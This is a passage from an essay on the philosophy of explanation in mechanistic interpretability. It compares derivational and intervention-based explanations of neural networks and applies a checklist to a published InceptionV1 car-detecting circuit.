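Some philosophers of mathematics answer that the dependence is determinate in only one direction. The counting network's inputs fix its output, but an output of 1 doesn't fix which input is on. This answer fails for a network with a single unit that computes y = 2x + 1, where only an input of 3 gives an output of 7. Marc Lange objects to the general answer on similar grounds, and Buijsman adds that engineers have tools for working back from outputs to inputs. Given a refused loan application, for example, such a tool looks for the smallest change that would get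 it approved.

Buijsman answers that software has an order of execution. Changing an input changes the later steps, but overwriting the output at the end of a run changes nothing earlier. This seems right, and it means that the direction of explanation comes from the program rather than the equation. Someone could write another program that takes y and computes x = (y − 1)/2, and in that program y would explain x.

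The same answer applies to training. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from a finished network, but the network doesn't explain why those examples were in the data, because the data came first. Behaviour can still help to explain weights. The errors a network makes on one set of examples determine the next adjustment, so they partly explain the weights it has afterwards, but not the weights that produced the errors.

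Explanations by constraint don't follow the steps of any program, so the order of execution can't determine their direction. Buijsman accepts that something else must determine it.

He also notes that a computer's output matches the abstract network's only if there are no bugs or malfunctions. Rounding can make the outputs differ too, as the varying answers about Richard Feynman showed. Explaining what a particular machine wrote therefore also requires premises about the machine.

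### Mechanisms and theorems

Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask which kind of explanation interpretability researchers are looking for. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- They are about the network itself, and not about the software that chooses the next token.
- They refer to things that really exist in the network.
- They trace how the behaviour comes about, step by step and without gaps.
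- They make predictions that could turn out to be false.

The third condition excludes explanations that only cite a law, such as saying that a metal rod got longer because metals expand when heated. It allows the explanation that the rod's atoms vibrated more vigorously and so moved further apart on average, because this describes a mechanism.

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, interpretability researchers "are not primarily interested in proving theorems about neural networks". They want to know why networks generalise to new inputs as they do. They start with a complete mathematical description of a network and do experiments to understand it, which reverses the usual order of science. Physicists, for example, observe something and then look for mathematics to describe it.

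Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a record of every step of a network's calculation is a formal proof that the input gives that output. They call this record the "straightforward explanation". It is always available, but they think it is usually a bad explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Still, it seems to meet all four of their conditions, so they nearly agree with Erasmus and colleagues on whether the calculation explains the output. They differ mainly in caring much more about whether the explanation is good.

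They also want an explanation to match the network's activations at every layer, as well as its outputs. Suppose someone says that the counting network compares its inputs. This account gives the right output for all four input combinations. But when only the second input is on, it predicts activations of 0 and 1 for the two units, whereas the actual activations are 1 and 0.

Proofs can still be useful. *Evaluating Explanations*, by the same two authors, recommends compact proofs as a test of explanations, because a good explanation should shorten the proof of a network's accuracy, as it did for Gross and colleagues.

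The field needs a measure of this kind. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two teams that studied the same kind of network and published incompatible mechanisms, though each looked valid. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, who proposed a more complete account, couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

A proof can make us overestimate or underestimate how well we understand something, though. Zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing about why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use them to show that good reasons to believe something needn't explain it. A correct explanation may also yield a poor guarantee, because small errors accumulate in the worst-case bounds. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Although a good guarantee from a short proof is strong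 evidence for an explanation, a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against it.

Work from 2026 has developed both approaches. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a network as an object of "empirical mathematics". It requires a mechanistic explanation to predict new examples and be testable by interventions, and doesn't mention proof. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that researchers took on causal commitments when they set out to reverse engineer networks, so they should say exactly which variables and interventions they mean. This is compatible with Buijsman's view, since he keeps the variables and interventions.

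*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image-processing networks and prove guarantees about them. One guarantee is that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous range of inputs, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can objectively verify or compare mechanistic explanations without a formal framework, and they propose one that scores explanations by their faithfulness and complexity. Ayonrinde, a co-author, denies that interpretability is mainly about theorems, so that view is evidently compatible with wanting more mathematics in the field.

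The two approaches differ most in what they let us rule out, because a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, while an intervention shows what happened only on the inputs we tried. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, there is still a clear gap between mechanistic explanations and guarantees of safety. A mechanism without a proof isn't enough for someone who needs a guarantee.

### A checklist

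We can classify an explanation that starts from weights by asking five questions:

1. Is the explanandum stated exactly, including the inputs it covers?
2. Are all the premises there?
3. Is there evidence for the links between activations and words?
4. Has anyone checked the deduction?
5. Is it shorter than running the network on every input it covers?

If the first four answers are yes, the explanation is derivational. If the fifth is no, the derivation may still be correct, but we learn no more from it than from running the network. An explanation that lacks complete premises or a checked deduction is non-derivational, and we should judge it by its interventions and predictions instead.

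An explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to reproduce everything the model does, so the fifth question doesn't set an impossible standard. It may seem to if, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says in a remark Páez quotes, a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model.

We can try the checklist on a circuit that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2020. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this circuit to illustrate how networks develop useful concepts that nobody gave them. The network, InceptionV1, sorts photographs into categories, and one of its neurons responds to cars. In the layer below, neurons respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights between them show that windows raise the car neuron's activation near the top of the area that neuron covers and lower it near the bottom. Wheels raise it near the bottom and lower it near the top.

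Here is a simplified version with invented weights. Let w₁ and w₂ be 1 if there are windows in the upper and lower half of the area, and 0 if not. Let h₁ and h₂ be the same for wheels. Then

car = ReLU(w₁ − w₂ + h₂ − h₁ − 1)

An upright car has windows above wheels, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. A house with windows only in the upper half gives 1 − 1 = 0. So we can deduce that this neuron responds to upright cars but not to upside-down ones.

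The real neuron is more complicated. Its activation depends on 512 kinds of feature at 25 positions each, or 12,800 numbers, and the published account describes three of the kinds. This is how the account compares with simply running the network on one photograph:

| Question | Running the network | The car circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Explanandum stated? | Yes, one output | Partly, since "responds to cars" doesn't specify which photographs |
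| Premises complete? | Yes, with the software included | No, 509 kinds of feature are missing |
| Links justified? | None needed if the output is a number | Partly, from images that activate each neuron |
| Deduction checked? | Yes, the computer carries it out | No |
| Shorter than running the network? | No | Yes, much shorter |

The car circuit is therefore a non-derivational explanation, though some of its evidence comes from weights. It is also much more informative than the full calculation, which would never give us a reason to try turning the photograph upside down.

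To turn this account into a derivation, someone would have to specify a set of photographs and prove a limit on how much the other 509 kinds of feature can add to or subtract from the neuron's input on those photographs. The derivation would still explain only one neuron. In the next layer, the network spreads the signal for cars across several neurons that respond mostly to dogs, so a derivation of why the network labels a photograph "sports car" would have to include those neurons too.
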